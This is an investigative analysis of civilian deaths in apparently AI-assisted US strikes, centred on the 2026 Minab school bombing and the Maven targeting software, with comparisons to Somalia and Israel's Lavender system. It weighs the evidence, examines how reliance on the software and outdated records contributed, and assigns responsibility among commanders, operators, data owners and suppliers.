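Investigators can't work out whether an AI system failed if the military can't tell whether the strike involved AI. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM) said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the technology officer had meant.

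Airwars, a British group that documents civilian casualties, has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm. The assessments cover whether civilians died but so far have not covered the technology used to choose the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) now puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products, but investigators can use it only if the label stays with the target's record until the strike.

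### Minab: what public evidence establishes

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, a weapons inspector concluded that fragments from the site all appeared to come from Tomahawks, American cruise missiles that Iran isn't known to have. A UN fact-finding mission found that the school was "the intended point of impact". If so, the mistake was in the choice of target, rather than a missile missing the naval base next door.

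The number of dead depends on the source:

- Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- Amnesty International gives 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.
- Iranian state media give 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.
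- Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives at least 175 people.

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times, which reprinted Bloomberg's investigation in September 2026.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The images show that a fence separated the school from the IRGC's site, though they can't show what the IRGC kept there.

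### The chain that unnamed officials describe

What happened inside the American military is known mainly from people who spoke anonymously. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, and CNN's report in July relied on three people familiar with the decisions. Put together, their accounts run as follows:

1. The main US targeting database listed the site as an IRGC facility.
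2. In 2019, an analyst noticed that it had changed and wrote this in a system that wasn't connected to that database.
3. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the record, according to press reports cited in a letter from 25 senators on the U.S. Senate (2026) website.
4. Before the war, analysts updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first. Fixed sites like this one had lower priority.
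5. President Trump's administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express.
6. The record went into Maven with the others, and the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
7. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Officials could not explain why.
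8. Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on some targets was out of date. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency".

Nobody from the civilian-protection staff reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. Such reviews weren't mandatory, though they had become routine. The officials also said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

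According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, and commercial satellites had already recorded the fence and the playground by then. The military's images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the analysts may have misread them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so an investigator would want the image files.

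### People, AI or both

Six months before Bloomberg's investigation, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list over many years. These sources said the analysts had missed both the changes in the images and public information about the school. According to Reuters, a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can.

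This mostly fits Bloomberg's account, in which people also got the classification wrong. The officials Bloomberg cites add that reliance on Maven was part of the reason the later reviews didn't catch the mistake. Albergotti describes one check that might have caught it. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers can request a software comparison of old and new images, but only if they notice an anomaly first. It is unclear whether anyone requested one.

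Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target, so investigators need a copy of the February version to see what staff saw. The change doesn't prove that the old version was defective, since companies often add safeguards after accidents that weren't their fault.

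The accounts of the warnings are harder to reconcile. If staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and the targeting system did carry such flags, it is unclear why they didn't stop the strike. Perhaps the warnings never reached the screens of the people relying on Maven, who then took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was current. That would be an error of omission. Or perhaps the warnings did appear and commanders approved the targets anyway. In that case people overrode correct output, and teaching them to distrust machines would make things worse. Both explanations could be true, for different people. The second step of the investigation, reconstructing what the screens showed, should settle this.

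### Which of the four problems it was

Unintended harm is the best-supported explanation for Minab. The record was wrong, so software working as designed would still have presented a school as a military site. There is no public evidence of sabotage, and the accounts can be explained without it. Maven malfunctioned only if its specification required it to flag old records and it did not. Over-reliance is plausible because officials close to the investigation reported it, but they gave no figures, and haste could have produced the same approvals.

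One way to compare the causes is to imagine changing one at a time. The military experts Albergotti interviewed said the school would have come off the target list if the record had been correct. It is less certain that more time would have helped, because earlier reviews missed the change even without wartime pressure. Without Maven, planners would still have had the wrong record, and staff working by hand might well have approved it too. But they probably couldn't have prepared 1,000 targets in a few days, and a shorter list might not have included the school. Maven's speed could therefore have contributed to the strike even if Maven made no mistake.

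Investigators also need to know whether Minab was an isolated case. According to CNN, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose 600 of the targets were fixed sites. If a separate team checked a random 100 of their records and found four that described a military use that had ended, the best estimate would be 24 such records among the 600, with a plausible range of about 7 to 60.

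### The inquiry that Congress hasn't seen

The US military normally assesses a strike in three phases. The first two, which determine whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this phase by early July, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. His sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and said that CENTCOM had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. But a US official told CNN that a general from outside CENTCOM was conducting an independent investigation, which replaced the third phase.

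Keeping the two apart has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the target database and would have been reviewing its own work. But restricting access to the interviews also kept them from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used them to avoid another mistake.

The general submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, said that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of its completion. That deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing. No official report seems to have appeared by late November.

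### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

An investigation of one strike can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November, tries to answer that question for Somalia. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so Shabibi couldn't compare them with the others. Instead, he compared civilian harm before and after December 2017, when Maven reached an airbase that American special forces used there. He concludes that harm rose and that there is no evidence Maven reduced it.

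The rise alone can't show that Maven was the cause, because the rules on strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a stricter rule on strikes, according to The Intercept (2020). Oladipo writes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (2026) that the 2017 changes also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes and lowered the required certainty about civilian casualties.

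The number of strikes rose too. Task & Purpose, citing Airwars, counts 219 in Trump's first term. There were about four dozen in President Obama's eight years, so the annual rate rose about ninefold. More strikes can harm more civilians even if each strike is no riskier. If 4 of 40 strikes harmed civilians before Maven and 20 of 200 did afterwards, the number of strikes that harmed civilians would rise fivefold, but the risk from each strike would still be 10%.

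A better comparison would count harm per strike and use only the nine months after the rules changed as the "before" period. The looser rules would then apply in both periods, though there might be too few strikes for a clear answer. Researchers could also look for a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven came later. The most useful evidence would be a list of the strikes in which staff used Maven, which only the military can provide.

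Shabibi's weaker conclusion, that there is no evidence of a reduction, is easier to defend. It still counts against the claim that Maven has already made strikes safer for civilians, which would need evidence to support it.

US Africa Command, which runs the strikes in Somalia, doesn't seem to have replied to the study publicly. Its figures are far lower than those of outside groups. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. Part of the gap arises because the command accepts a death only if the evidence shows that a US strike was more likely than not responsible. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* says the command rejected a report of 10 to 12 deaths on that basis. If ten reports each have a 40% chance of being true, the command would count none of them, although about four are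 probably true. The command has also had to acknowledge harm in some cases where it first found none.

### A correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike

Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

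If Barakat is right, the model worked as intended by detecting a real vehicle, and the mistake was to treat its occupants as a threat. Running the video through the model again would produce the same correct box, so investigators who stopped there would find no fault with it and learn nothing about why the men died. They would also have to ask what the commander inferred from the box and what else he knew about the vehicle.

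### Israel's Lavender

Lavender reportedly classifies people instead of vehicles. At one stage it marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas, according to Airwars. If the reported internal estimate of one error in ten applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because a person could be listed without being attacked.

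The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and did not contain a list of confirmed operatives who were permissible targets. The critical accounts come from unnamed intelligence officers, and the military hasn't published records that would let outsiders check its denial.

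Approval times would help show whether analysts examine each target independently, as the military says they must. If most approvals came after about 20 seconds, with no second source open, it is hard to believe that they do. Investigators would also need to know whether commanders had seen the one-in-ten error estimate. If commanders had seen it and continued anyway, they had accepted that error rate as policy, so the errors were not a malfunction or a lapse by operators.

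### What outsiders can check without the logs

People without access to classified records identified the missile used in Minab from its fragments, dated the fence from satellite images and found public traces of the school. Airwars spent months documenting the names and ages of the dead, which the Associated Press used in its reconstruction, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. This kind of work can show who fired, what they hit, who died and what the attacker could have known from public sources.

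It can't show why the site was on the list, how Maven ranked it, or whether a warning appeared on anyone's screen. The public depends on leaks for that information. Leakers choose what to reveal and may want to protect their own office, so matching accounts from two officials in the same office are weaker evidence than matching accounts from officials in two offices that blame each other.

A military could answer many of the remaining questions without exposing its sources. It could publish the date somebody last checked the record, whether the screen showed a warning, how many people reviewed the target and how long each spent on it. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and the answer probably doesn't need to be secret either.

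The military can also make secret logs harder to alter without detection. On the day of a strike, it could give a court or an inspector general a hash of the sealed log, which would make any later change detectable without revealing the contents. The hash wouldn't show whether somebody had left out entries before sealing the log.

### Commander, operator, data owner and supplier

Under the laws of war, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The UN mission concluded that the United States failed to do so in Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, a finding that isn't binding, according to the Hindustan Times. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A state is responsible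 for what its armed forces do, whichever individual or contractor made the mistake, but that doesn't settle who should be disciplined or what has to change.

**The commander** decides how many targets to strike and how quickly, and can refuse to approve a target whose record is out of date. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had the warnings and the authority to act on them, and would bear much of the responsibility even though they didn't create the record. The same would apply to political leaders who demanded the pace and cut the staff who might have objected, if investigators find that these decisions affected the result.

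**The operator** is responsible for what a competent person could have noticed on that screen in the time available. In the tanker experiment, 34 of 40 other operators also approved the strike. Punishing the original operator would do little to prevent a similar strike, because most replacements would have done the same.

**The data owner**, which for American targets is mainly the Defense Intelligence Agency, has to keep records current and make sure corrections reach everyone who uses them. The analyst in 2019 seems to have noticed the change and written it down. The failure came afterwards, because the note went into a system that no targeting officer had to read. CENTCOM shares responsibility if it used the records without checking their age.

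**The supplier** must meet the specification and be honest about what the software can't do. Palantir's contract may well leave the quality of the data to the government. But the people familiar with its contracts also said that users of tools such as Maven commonly come to expect things the contract doesn't promise. Former senior officers who now work for Palantir help run the software at CENTCOM's headquarters. If any of them knew that staff expected Maven to catch old records, they should have corrected that expectation. No one has publicly reported that they knew.

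Maven's new checks make it more urgent to write these duties down. Staff who wrongly expected the software to look for outdated intelligence now have better reason to expect it, and may check even less themselves. Before relying on the new checks, CENTCOM should find out how many outdated records they miss and put in writing who has to look for those.
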